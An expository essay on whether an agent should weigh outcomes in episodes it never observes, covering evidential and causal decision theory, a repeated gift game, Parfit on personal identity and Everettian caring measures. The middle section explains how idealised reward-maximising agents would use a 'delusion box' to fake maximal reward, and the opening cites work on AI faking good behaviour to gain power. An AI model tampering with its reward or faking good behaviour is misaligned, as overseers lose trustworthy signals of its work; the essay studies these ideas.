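# Should an agent act on the consequences of episodes it will never observe?

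## The question, the terms and an example with numbers

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. Most textbook problems concern a choice that an agent faces once, but many agents face the same kind of choice repeatedly. A chess program plays thousands of games, a chatbot holds thousands of conversations, and two identical programs may work on the same problem in separate rooms. The agent in each run observes how that run turns out but never learns what happens in the other runs. Should its choice still depend on what happens in them, and if so, how?

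The question hardly arises when episodes are unrelated. It becomes difficult when an act in one episode changes what a later episode receives, or when episodes are so alike that the choice in one is good evidence of the choice in another. Both conditions hold in the example at the end of this section.

### Episodes and goals

An episode is one bounded run of an agent, such as a game, a conversation or a day, after which the next run starts afresh. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Common definitions there describe an episode as the set of states between an initial state and a terminal state. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training so as to gain power later, notes that such definitions leave open how anyone picks the two end points. In practice the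 designer picks them, and usually picks something natural: one game of chess for a chess program, one exchange with a user for a chatbot. (Carlsmith himself mostly works with a different unit, the "incentivized episode", meaning the stretch of time over which training directly pressures a system to care about consequences.)

Several things can keep an agent from observing what happens outside its own episode. The designer may reset the environment and wipe the agent's memory between runs. Copies (other runs of the same or nearly the same decision procedure, at another time or place) may be unable to communicate when they run side by side. Sometimes the episode ends before the outcome occurs. Even then, one episode can affect another. A chatbot that gives a user bad advice on Monday may face the results in a new conversation on Tuesday, with no way to recognise that it caused them.

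An agent's goals are also distinct from what it can observe. A goal is episode-bound if it counts only what happens within the agent's present episode. A beyond-episode goal also counts what happens in other episodes, whether or not the agent observes it. In Carlsmith's example, one agent wants as many gold coins as possible in the next ten minutes, and another wants as many as possible over all time. If training gives rewards only at the ten-minute mark, both may earn the same reward, and then nobody could tell them apart from the rewards alone. The agents behave differently once they can give up coins within the ten minutes to get more coins afterwards.

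An episode-bound goal need not mention episodes or time. An agent might care that its answer to a user is honest and not care what the answer leads to afterwards, and Carlsmith counts that goal as episode-bound. A goal that sounds small can also extend beyond the episode. Suppose an agent has five minutes to work on a mathematical problem and wants it solved, whether or not that happens within the five minutes. In Carlsmith's deliberately odd version, the agent spends its time writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem some time in the next century, because it calculates that the letter gives the better chance of a solution. Training would penalise the letter, since the problem is still unsolved when the time runs out, but the agent's goal is coherent.

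### Two ways to value an option

A goal ranks outcomes, but the agent has to rank its options, and it rarely knows which outcome an option will lead to. The standard method is to calculate each option's expected utility. The agent lists the states the world might be in, multiplies the value of the option's outcome in each state by a probability for that state, and adds up the products. Two theories use this method but differ in which probability they use.

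Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should judge an act by how good the world probably is, given that one does it. With A for the act, S for the possible states and U(A, S) for the value of doing A in state S, the formula is:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A, S)

Here P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should judge an act by what it would bring about, and it needs a causal probability in the same place:

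V(A) = Σ P(S // A) × U(A, S)

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the double stroke for the probability that S would hold if the agent were to do A. If the act cannot influence S, this is just the unconditional probability of S, which is the same for every option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes an auspicious act, which is a sign of good things, from an efficacious one, which produces them, though the same act is often both.

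EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is correct. Under the EDT formula, the opaque box alone is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, while both boxes are worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. Under the CDT formula, the choice cannot affect the prediction, because the prediction has already been made. If p is the probability that the opaque box contains the million, that box is worth 1,000,000p and both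 boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p.

People who would take one box point out that those who did so nearly always left with a million. People who would take both reply that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports no sign of a consensus.

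The prisoner's dilemma against a twin replaces the predictor with another agent. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), two agents who reason the same way sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. A follower of EDT cooperates, because that is excellent evidence that the twin does too.

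Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that these are one puzzle in two costumes. Each prisoner can keep a thousand or decline it, and gets a million if and only if the other declines; the other prisoner stands where the predictor stood. Lewis also worked out how good a twin one needs. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the agent thinks that the other will match its choice with an average probability above (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. So a rather poor copy will do. What matters is correlation, meaning how far one agent's choice is evidence about what another agent chooses, without causing it. (Lewis himself would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were.)

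Yudkowsky and Soares defend another way to reach cooperation. On their view, the twins carry out the same decision procedure, and each should ask which output of that procedure would have the best results, as if choosing for both. The twins are then linked by a shared rule, which is more than a statistical pattern but less than one twin's choice causing the other's. Whether it makes sense to choose for both depends partly on where the agent ends. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, observe that one might think one controls the action of both copies or only one's own, depending on how one draws the boundary around "yourself".

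### One unit today or ten for tomorrow

The twins act once and then compare winnings. Episodes usually follow one another, and Carlsmith gives a small example with that shape. Each day an agent either takes 1 unit for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. Each day is one episode. The unit can be money, reward or anything else the agent wants; assume that it is worth the same on every day, that the agents on different days are copies of one another, and that all of them know the rules. Today's agent then ends the day with one of four amounts:

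| | Yesterday's agent took | Yesterday's agent gave |
|---|---|---|
| Today's agent takes | 1 | 11 |
| Today's agent gives | 0 | 10 |

The agent on the first day has no predecessor, so it gets 1 if it takes and 0 if it gives. On every day, whatever happened before, an agent gets 1 unit more by taking than by giving. Yet over thirty days, agents that all take collect 30 units in total, while agents that all give collect 290. Each of the twenty-nine givers after the first receives 10, and the last gift goes to the agent on day thirty-one.

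In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players can give to each other. Here, each agent can give only to the next day's agent. Today's agent may benefit from yesterday's gift but cannot repay it, and it gets nothing back for helping tomorrow's agent. Today's choice has a causal connection to tomorrow, since a gift adds 10 units to tomorrow's episode. Its connection to yesterday is at most evidential. If today's agent gives, that is some reason to think that yesterday's agent, a copy facing the same choice, also gave.

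How strong a reason depends on what the agent knows when it chooses, so it helps to separate two variants.

In the sealed variant, the agent chooses before it learns what the previous day's agent did, as if any gift from yesterday were in a sealed envelope that it opens only at the end of the day. If it thinks a gift and no gift equally likely, Carlsmith's figures are an expected 5 units for giving and 6 for taking. Those figures assume that the odds stay at one half whichever way the agent chooses, which a follower of EDT would question. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a similar test for learning programs, in which an agent plays each round against its past self without observing what that past self did.

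In the open variant, the agent already knows whether it received a gift. After a gift it chooses between 10 and 11 units, and after no gift between 0 and 1. Its own choice therefore no longer gives it any evidence about yesterday. Tomorrow's agent will also know what today's agent did, so today's choice could influence tomorrow's choice as well as tomorrow's holdings.

The agent never sees the next day in either variant, so it never sees what its gift achieved. It can use its holdings at the end of the day to work out what its predecessor did, because each of the four amounts in the table fits only one history.

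What the agent should do depends on whether its goal includes units that arrive on other days and, separately, on which links between its choice and those days it should take into account. In the sealed variant, two followers of CDT who agree on which links count can still choose differently, solely because their goals differ. One with an episode-bound goal takes the unit, since nothing it does can alter what is in the envelope. One that wants as many units as possible over all days gives, because giving up 1 unit today causes a gain of 10 tomorrow.

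An agent with the same episode-bound goal may still give 10 units to its successor if it follows EDT instead. It cares about nothing beyond today, including the successor, but if its correlation with yesterday's agent is strong enough, giving is a sign of a full envelope.

Somebody who saw only the gift could not tell whether the agent gave because its goal extends past the day or because its decision theory counts evidence. An agent that cares only about its own episode may still take the others into account, because its choice is linked to theirs. An agent that considers only effects may do so too, if its goal includes later episodes. The open variant can help to tell the two kinds of giver apart, since knowing yesterday's choice removes the evidential reason to give but not the concern for tomorrow.

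To work out such a case, one first asks whether outcomes that the agent never observes can matter to it, and whether its goal covers its copies and successors. The next step is to ask how the agent's choice is linked to those outcomes. This involves valuing each option by its effects and by the evidence it provides, then considering the choice of a whole policy instead of a single act, and then adjusting for an agent that does not know which episode it is in, has very many copies, or is unsure which theory is right. One can then consider agents that people build or train to disregard other episodes, and the experiments that show what such agents do.

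## Decide whether outcomes the agent never observes can matter to its goal

In the gift game, today's agent never sees its 10 units arrive. Someone could argue that the units can't matter to the agent because it doesn't observe them, because they arrive after its day is over, or because they go to somebody else. Each reason sets a different limit on what a goal can cover.

### Three borders

Suppose that a chatbot is helping a user to mend a leaking tap, and that one conversation is one episode. An outcome may or may not be something the chatbot observes, and it may fall inside or outside the conversation:

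| | The chatbot observes it | The chatbot never observes it |
|---|---|---|
| During the conversation | The user writes that the dripping has stopped | Water runs into a cupboard and the user does not mention it |
| Outside the conversation | The user pastes in last month's conversation and adds that the repair held | The joint gives way a week later |

When people speak of other episodes, they usually have outcomes like the burst joint in mind. The wet cupboard goes unobserved but is still within the episode, so an episode-bound goal can include it. The report on last month's repair is the opposite case, because it tells the agent about an outcome outside its episode. The gift game has a similar case, since by evening today's agent can work out what yesterday's agent did.

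A third border separates what happens to the agent from what happens to anyone or anything else. Everything in the table happens to the user or the user's kitchen. If the operator deletes the notes that the chatbot is keeping, that happens to the chatbot, whether or not it notices. Whether the units that reach tomorrow's agent also go "to" today's agent depends on personal identity and on how one counts copies. (All these outcomes do occur. Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about choosing policies, concerns an outcome that the agent already knows did not occur.)

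Philosophers have discussed these borders mainly in the theory of well-being, which is about what makes a life good for the person who lives it. This theory doesn't cover every goal, because a person can want things that do nothing for her own well-being. But it includes the most careful arguments about whether a fact can matter for someone who never learns of it.

### Counting what one never learns

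In 1974 Robert Nozick described an experience machine. A person floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and she believes it is all real. Nozick asked whether one should plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse. Yet if experience were all that made a life good, hardly any real life would be as good as one in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites a 2014 list by Weijers of twenty-eight scholars who wrote that the example refutes theories on which only mental states matter.

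Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, is more doubtful. She knew of no rigorous test of how most people would answer. People might also refuse because they fear a malfunction, are attached to the life they have, or want to know what happens to the people they love, and none of these reasons shows that life in the machine would be worse for them. She prefers a version based on an idea of Roger Crisp's, in which nobody has to choose. Molly lives a splendid life of a hundred years. Scientists connect her twin Polly to the machine at birth, and Polly has exactly the same experiences. Anyone who thinks Molly had the better life must believe that something besides experience affects how good a life is.

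The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* suggests that the best reply for a hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain count, is to admit that the example is appealing and explain why in hedonist terms. People get more pleasure from reading or playing games if they do not aim at pleasure, so they may benefit from believing that these activities have a value of their own, even if the belief is false. That would also explain the preference for Molly's life. The example therefore challenges hedonism but does not settle whether it is true.

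Polly's life might be worse because the facts are not as she wants them to be, or because she does not know the facts. Hawkins separates these explanations with four lives that differ only in whether Polly achieves a goal and whether she finds out. If only fulfilled desires count, the two lives in which she succeeds are equally good, and both are better than the two in which she fails. If only knowledge counts, the two lives in which she finds out are equally good, even though she fails in one of them, and success she never learns of adds nothing. So someone can reject the experience machine and still deny that unobserved outcomes matter.

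Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that something can be bad for a person who never learns of it. If what you don't know couldn't hurt you, a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back would suffer no misfortune as long as he never noticed. Nor would it harm him if the executor of his will ignored his wishes. Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, so the unhappiness does not explain why betrayal is bad.

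Hawkins describes a view that could withstand this argument, though she does not defend it. On this view, facts themselves have value for a person, but only if she knows them. A false friend who keeps the secret well would then have prevented the harm, which is hard to believe.

Nagel extends the point to the dead. He suggests that breaking a deathbed promise injures the person who has died, and that for some purposes one can treat time as another kind of distance. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, argues more fully, using the example of an exile who tried hard to bring up his children well and will never hear of them again. Partly because of his mistakes, one becomes unemployable, another has a breakdown and a third becomes a petty thief. If he wanted above all to be a successful parent, his life has gone worse than he knows. Suppose instead that the children's lives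 go wrong only after he dies. Death prevents him from finding out, but exile would have done the same, so anyone who thinks his ignorance is irrelevant in exile cannot consistently hold that death makes the difference.

The same argument applies to outcomes after the agent's life or episode ends. It does not prove that a goal must include them, but a goal that excludes them needs some reason other than the agent's ignorance. The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed such a limit in 1980. Heathwood explains in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that Overvold counted only desires for states of affairs that require the person to exist at the time they hold. This excludes benefits and harms after death.

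### Limits on what benefits the agent

Some philosophers accept what James Griffin called the experience requirement. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, states it as the claim that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. This is weaker than the claim that only experiences have value, and it does not require anyone to observe the outcome itself. A secret betrayal could harm a man by making his friends a little colder to him, even if he never learned why, but it could not harm him if it had no effect on his experience.

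Other writers use the phrase for the different idea that a good life must contain good experiences. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, for example, takes well-being to be happiness that does not rest on false information or on values that are not the person's own. On this view, a person can be worse off than she thinks, as a deceived spouse may be, but not better off. An unobserved failure can therefore reduce her well-being, but an unobserved success cannot make up for a lack of happiness.

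Parfit himself argues for a limit on which desires count toward well-being. He imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease thought to be fatal, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never hears that the stranger was later cured. If well-being were simply the fulfilment of one's desires, the cure would have made Parfit's life go better. He finds that implausible, and so do many others.

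The case of the stranger on the train differs from the exile's in whom the desire is about. Both men lack news of the outcome, yet Parfit thinks that an unfulfilled desire like the exile's can make a life worse. He limits the theory to desires about one's own life and calls the result the Success Theory. The exile's wish to have been a good parent is about his own life. A wish that his children should fare well is not, so on this theory his life does not go worse if an avalanche kills one of them. By the same rule, the cure itself would not benefit Parfit even if a letter told him of it. The stranger on the train therefore belongs to the third border, between what happens to the agent and what happens to others.

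Even that border is hard to draw. Heathwood gives the example of fans who badly want their team to win. A victory seems to be good for a fan, although the desire is about the team. He reports that the wider problem of desires about things far from the person's own life still has no generally accepted solution.

### A reason to act without a benefit

Suppose Parfit could have paid for the stranger's treatment before leaving the train. He wants the stranger to live, and the treatment would help. That looks like a good reason to pay, even if he will never learn the result or benefit from it.

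To deny that outcomes a person never observes can matter to her goals, one would have to add egoism to a theory of well-being. Egoism is the view that a person's strongest reason is always to advance her own well-being, and no theory of well-being implies it. Hawkins makes the same distinction when she discusses the experience machine. People can want the good of others for its own sake, and she thinks she would want to know what happened to those she loves even if knowing did her no good. Heathwood mentions that Overvold restricted which desires count toward a person's well-being in order to account for self-sacrifice. If fulfilling any desire benefited the person who had it, someone who gave up her comfort for a cause she cared about more would not be sacrificing anything.

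The utilities in the last section's formulas therefore measure how far an outcome meets the agent's goal, which need not be the same as how well the agent fares. An agent in the gift game that wants as many units as possible over all days has a reason to give, even if tomorrow's units don't benefit it. The distinction is especially useful for computer programs, because a simple program may have no experiences. Under the experience requirement, nothing could then be good or bad for the program, but it could still choose its acts by a utility function.

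### Reward signals and models of the world

Whether unobserved outcomes can matter to an agent's goal depends on what its designer makes the input to its utility function. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies idealised agents modelled on AIXI, a mathematical description of an optimal agent that no computer could run in full. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation. A utility function assigns a number to the history of actions and observations so far, and a horizon function sets how much the utility at each future step counts. Each observation gives the reinforcement-learning agent a reward between 0 and 1, which is its utility at that step.

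Ring and Orseau then place a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The agent's action now has two parts, an ordinary act for the environment and a small program for the box. The environment responds to the act with an observation, and the box runs the program on it and passes the result to the agent. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can send it a program that replaces every reward with 1, the maximum.

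Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r be the average reward that it expects without the box. Per step, using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the full reward if there were no box. The first amount exceeds the second once

P > 1 / (2 − r)

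The agent will use the box by the time P passes two thirds if honest work earns 0.5 on average, or about 0.91 if honest work earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to rise as high as necessary.

The agent can leave the rest of each observation unchanged, see that its task is undone, and keep receiving a reward of 1. So an agent may observe an outcome that its goal gives no weight.

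Two of the other agents that Ring and Orseau describe also use the box. One has the goal of observing a particular pattern, and the other tries to predict its observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because observations it creates itself teach it little about the environment.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a different kind of utility function. He starts from his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on a model of the world that he has inferred from past observations, without observing the dogs at the moment. His agent does the same in two steps. First it looks for the model q that best explains its history h, which means the one that maximises

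P(h | q) × ρ(q)

where ρ(q) is the probability that the agent gave the model beforehand, higher for simpler models. Then it calculates the utility of the history from the states inside that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × U(h, z)

Each z is a possible history of the model's internal states, including states the agent never observes, and U measures how good that history would be. The observations help determine how probable each z is, but not how good it is.

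In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on/off variables, s, r and v. The agent can see s and v but never r. Its utility is 1 at each step where its action matches r and 0 otherwise. r always equals the previous value of s, so an agent that watches s knows which action to take. The next value of s follows from earlier values by a rule that fails at random 1% of the time.

This agent also has a delusion box, which lets it set its readings of s and v to anything it likes. If it uses the box, it can no longer see s and has to predict it. By Hibbard's rules, its chance of matching r then drops from 100% to 99% after one step without seeing s, and falls towards 50% if it continues. This lowers its expected utility, so it leaves the box alone. The agent is pursuing a match with r, which it never observes, and it wants to observe s only because s is evidence about r.

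If the rule for s never failed, the agent could learn it once, stop observing, and still match r every time. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, such an agent no longer values observation once its model is accurate.

Hibbard's solution has other limits. He shows by example that some agents will not delude themselves, but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and a description such as "John Smith is healthy" is useful only if the agent can find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health. The model may also be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the same proposal, gives the example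 of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

A designer who bases utility on a model of the world still has to choose how far into the future the goal extends. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later statement of the approach, has the agent evaluate its utility at every time step, so its existence is a continuing process rather than a single episode with a final goal. But the designer could give the same kind of utility a horizon that ends with the conversation. The chatbot would then care about the wet cupboard that it never sees, but not about the joint that gives way next week. A reward maximiser with a horizon of many conversations would care about next week's reward signal, but not about the cupboard or the joint.

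### Acting on what one cannot check

An agent often can't discover its mistakes about outcomes it never observes. In an expected utility calculation, this lack of feedback affects the probabilities the agent should assign to those outcomes, not their utilities. It therefore isn't enough to support the practical argument that the agent might do better to ignore them and concentrate on what it can check, since that argument depends on a claim about utilities.

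Suppose an agent in the gift game has a goal that counts units on all days equally. Giving uses up 1 unit and adds 10 tomorrow if the gift arrives, which happens with probability p. If the gift has no other effects, giving is better whenever 10p > 1, or p > 0.1. An agent that puts p at 0.5 still expects a net gain of 4 units. Doubt about delivery lowers the value of giving, and enough doubt removes the reason to give, but never learning whether the gift arrived doesn't lower that value further. The news would come too late to improve the choice anyway.

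An agent that never learns how its actions turned out loses information that could improve its later choices. If its model is wrong, it may repeat the same mistake every day, so it has good reason to be less confident and to look for other evidence. In the gift game it may find some, because a gift from yesterday shows that gifts can get through.

Sometimes there is no such evidence. Suppose the agent thinks a gift is as likely to destroy 10 units tomorrow as to add them. The two possibilities cancel out and giving still loses the agent 1 unit today, so it takes the unit, just as it would if it cared only about today. The two agents would behave differently if somebody offered to tell them beforehand which effect the gift would have. The agent that cares about tomorrow would give if the gift would add units, for a net gain of 9, and take otherwise. The information is therefore worth up to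 4.5 units to it. An agent that cared only about its own holdings today, and whose choice was no evidence about yesterday's gift, would not trade any units for the information.

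## Decide whether copies and successors fall within the goal

An agent's goal can include tomorrow's units even if the agent will never observe them. In the gift game, those units go to another run of the program, so the goal includes them only if it covers units that other runs receive.

### "More coins for me"

The goal "more coins anywhere" is impartial, since it ranks outcomes by the number of coins, regardless of who holds them. The goal "more coins for me" is indexical, which means that nobody can state it in full without a word such as "I", "here" or "now". These words refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when.

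Suppose someone runs the same program in two rooms, and each run holds some coins. If the goal is "more coins anywhere", both runs try to maximise the combined total. If it is "more coins for me", each run tries to maximise its own coins, so the two runs would send the next coin to different rooms even though their code and the wording of their goal are identical.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, draws a similar distinction between kinds of reasons. A reason is agent-neutral if it is a reason for everyone, and agent-relative if it may be a reason for the agent alone. He adds that two people with a common aim may still have different things to do, because only one of them can help. That doesn't make their reasons agent-relative in his sense. In the gift game, only today's agent can send anything to tomorrow, but impartial copies on every other day would agree that it should. If each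 copy wanted units for itself, they would disagree. Tomorrow's agent would want today's to give, but today's would rather keep its unit, although it would hope that yesterday's agent gave.

The word "me" is also ambiguous, since it could mean this run, every run of the program, or whatever continues from this run later. Anyone who says that a selfish agent would obviously take the unit is assuming that "me" means this run.

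### Partial about persons, neutral about time

In ordinary prudence, "me" is wider and covers a person's whole life, so someone who puts herself first still saves for her old age. Parfit calls the theory behind this the self-interest theory. It holds that each person has most reason to do whatever makes her own life, as a whole, go best. On this theory, every part of her life counts equally, but other lives don't count in their own right.

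Parfit argues that this combination can be attacked from two sides. An impartial moralist treats all persons and all times alike, while a present-aim theorist treats neither alike and holds that people have most reason to do what best fulfils their current desires. The self-interest theorist can ask the moralist, "Why should I give up my happiness for the greater happiness of somebody else?" But the present-aim theorist can then ask the self-interest theorist, "Why should I give up what I want now for my greater happiness later?" Parfit finds the beginnings of this argument in the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who he thinks never saw how strong it was.

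The argument relies on a formal analogy between "I" and "now". "I" picks out a person as "now" picks out a time, and anyone making a decision asks, "What shall I do now?" If a reason can have force for only one person, it seems that it can also have force for that person at only one time. The self-interest theorist could insist that reasons must hold across time, but arguments for that may also show that reasons must hold across persons, which would support the moralist's position instead.

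Parfit mentions that if a person could be in several places at once, she would have to ask what to do here as well as now. He sets this case aside because it is impossible for people, but a program can be in several places at once, at least if two runs side by side count as one program in two places. By his reasoning, a program's reasons for acting could then be relative to a single run at a single time.

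That doesn't by itself support episode-bound goals, and Parfit warns against a similar confusion. He imagines being in agony that will end permanently in a minute. Pressing a button would stop the agony at once, but it would return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about the quality of his present state of mind would press the button, which Parfit calls absurd. The present-aim theory doesn't recommend pressing it, because a person's present desires can be about any time. Likewise, an agent that wants today to maximise units over all days is following its present aim when it gives. The theory tells the agent to act on its current goal, but doesn't specify how far into the future that goal extends.

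Defenders of self-interest can reply that reasons extend over time, so if you will have a reason tomorrow to fulfil tomorrow's desires, you have that reason today. Parfit answers that people can lose reasons when their aims change, so the force of some reasons does not extend over time.

A second reply is that concern for oneself is supremely rational, and that it is irrational to care as much about anything else. Parfit tests this with the case of a man who chooses a painful death to save several other people. The rest of his life would have been well worth living, and he would have felt no remorse if he had refused. The self-interest theorist has to call this choice irrational even though the man knows the facts, thinks clearly and is doing what he most wants. Parfit thinks that a desire to save others, or to produce a masterpiece, is no less rational than concern for oneself, though he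 admits that he hasn't proved it.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, doubts that the self-interest theorist needs a special argument for treating persons and times differently. Adams points out that Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he wouldn't give to the smell of eucalyptus, and offers no argument for that either. Parfit presumably finds the difference between the two sensations obvious. If so, the dispute is about which differences people find obvious.

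Sidgwick gave a more substantial defence. He thought that the distinction between one individual and another was real and fundamental, so each person could reasonably treat her own life as special. This depends on a life having a deep unity, which Parfit denies. In *Comments* (1986), Parfit extends the separateness of persons to the stages of a single life, and suggests that making up for a loss at one time with a gain at another is as problematic as making up for one person's loss with a gain to someone else. His overall conclusion, quoted in *Parfit's P*, is that we should reject the self-interest theory and accept a critical version of the present-aim theory, on which some desires can be irrational.

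The argument is most effective against someone who claims that reason requires this particular boundary, and less effective against an agent that simply has a goal with that boundary. A designer can write a utility function that counts all the days of one program equally and ignores every other program, and this is consistent with expected utility theory.

### One person, two successors

The phrase "all the days of one program" assumes that there is a fact about which later runs are the same program. Cases of fission, in which one person becomes two, make this doubtful. In Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality*, a woman called Pre enters a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans and vaporises her body and simultaneously creates two duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco, each exactly like her in body and mind.

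If only Lefty had appeared, many people would say that Pre had survived the trip. With two duplicates, Lefty and Righty, it is hard to say what happened to her. They are different people, so if identity is one-to-one, they can't both be Pre, and choosing between them would be arbitrary. Yet it would be strange for Pre to regard the result as death, since she has one more successor than in the case where she seemed to survive.

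Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, as Greaves (2003) describes it in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, what matters is that there will be later stages of a person with the right similarity and causal connection to one's present stage. A person with two such successors should therefore care about both as her future selves. According to Greaves, this is all that caring about one's future ever amounted to, whether or not people realised it.

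Continuity of this kind comes in degrees and can branch. Lefty and Righty are each continuous with Pre but not with each other. Suppose the agents in the gift game all start from the same saved file and pass on only the units. Today's agent and tomorrow's then have a common origin, as Lefty and Righty do, but tomorrow's doesn't continue today's. An agent that cared only about its own continuation would therefore have no reason to give. If each day's agent passed its memory to the next, tomorrow's agent would be a successor in Parfit's sense, and the same goal would favour giving.

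### Each moment on its own

Hedden draws a different lesson from fission. He argues that what Lefty ought to believe depends on Lefty's evidence, whether or not Lefty is the same person as Pre, the person who divided. He generalises this into a theory about time-slices, where a time-slice is a person at one time. For judging rationality, he argues, two time-slices of one person are not related in an importantly different way from time-slices of two people. On his view, what someone ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what she believed before, and she should treat her own past and future beliefs like anybody else's.

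He also uses a story by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius about two roads to Shangri-La. A fair coin decides whether a traveller goes by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains as she arrives. A traveller who went by the mountains was certain of it on the way. Once she arrives, her confidence should fall to one half, because she would now have the same memory whichever road she took. A program that restarts on Tuesday with an empty memory is in a simpler version of her position, because it can reason only from the information that has reached it, whatever Monday's run found out.

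The usual objection is that agents whose beliefs don't fit together over time can accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. In Hedden's example, an agent thinks that E is 50% likely and that H is 75% likely if E is true, but after learning E it would put H at only 65%. A bookie pays it a cent to accept two bets that it considers fair. If E turns out to be true, he pays it another cent to accept a third bet, which it also considers fair by then. Whatever happens, the bets lose $5 altogether.

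Hedden replies that the earlier and later selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which accepting the bets counts as defecting. We don't usually think that prisoners who defect are irrational, so he sees no reason to think so here. (Someone who believes that twins should cooperate would dispute the comparison at that point.)

One could likewise say that if the agents in the gift game all take, their poor total doesn't show that any of them was irrational. Hedden acknowledges a difference, since prisoners don't care about each other, whereas people presumably care about their later selves. He answers that if you ought to care about your later selves, your present preferences should reflect that, and there is no further rule against being exploited over time.

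His paper is mainly about belief, but this suggests how to treat an agent made of episodes. Each run chooses on its own information and by its own goal. If that goal includes later runs, the run has a reason to give something up for them. If it doesn't, the run isn't inconsistent merely because its choice leaves other runs worse off. "Each run stands alone" is then a rule for judging runs, and a run judged this way may still care a great deal about the others.

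Some philosophers think that rationality also makes demands over time. Abelard Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, defends norms for mental processes against Hedden's objections. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one such norm, which is to fill in the details of partly worked-out plans. Suppose Monday's run starts a long piece of work and leaves a note with half the steps missing. If this norm applies across runs, Tuesday's run ought to fill them in. On Hedden's view, the note is information, and how much it matters depends on the goals of Tuesday's run. Hedden still defends his theory. Dizikes (2026), in *Using reason, again and again*, quotes him as saying that the time slice is the "locus of rationality".

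### Giving successors different weights

An agent may also care about all its successors but not equally. Greaves considers such an agent under the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world, so an observer has a successor in every branch. The theory also gives each branch a weight, the squared size of a number called its amplitude, which physicists ordinarily treat as the probability of the result.

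It is hard to see what that probability could be if every result occurs. Greaves thinks that an observer who knows the theory has nothing to be uncertain about beforehand. She knows that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down". Instead, she should care about her successors in proportion to the weights of their branches, and Greaves calls these degrees of concern a caring measure. The value of an act is then

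V(A) = Σ w(i) × U(A, i)

where w(i) is the weight of branch i and U(A, i) is the value of what happens there if the agent does A. This has the same form as expected utility. But w(i) measures how much the agent cares about a successor who will certainly exist, where a probability would measure how likely it is that things will turn out that way.

Suppose a bet wins 3 coins in a branch with weight 0.2 and loses 1 coin in a branch with weight 0.8. Under the caring measure, the bet is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 coins, so the agent refuses it. An agent that cared equally about both successors would value it at (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 coin and accept.

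The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to prove from axioms of rational choice that agents must use the branch weights. One axiom requires an agent not to care how a quantity is measured, as long as the initial state and the payoffs are the same. Greaves finds this hard to justify for an agent that isn't uncertain, so she accepts the weighting as more or less basic.

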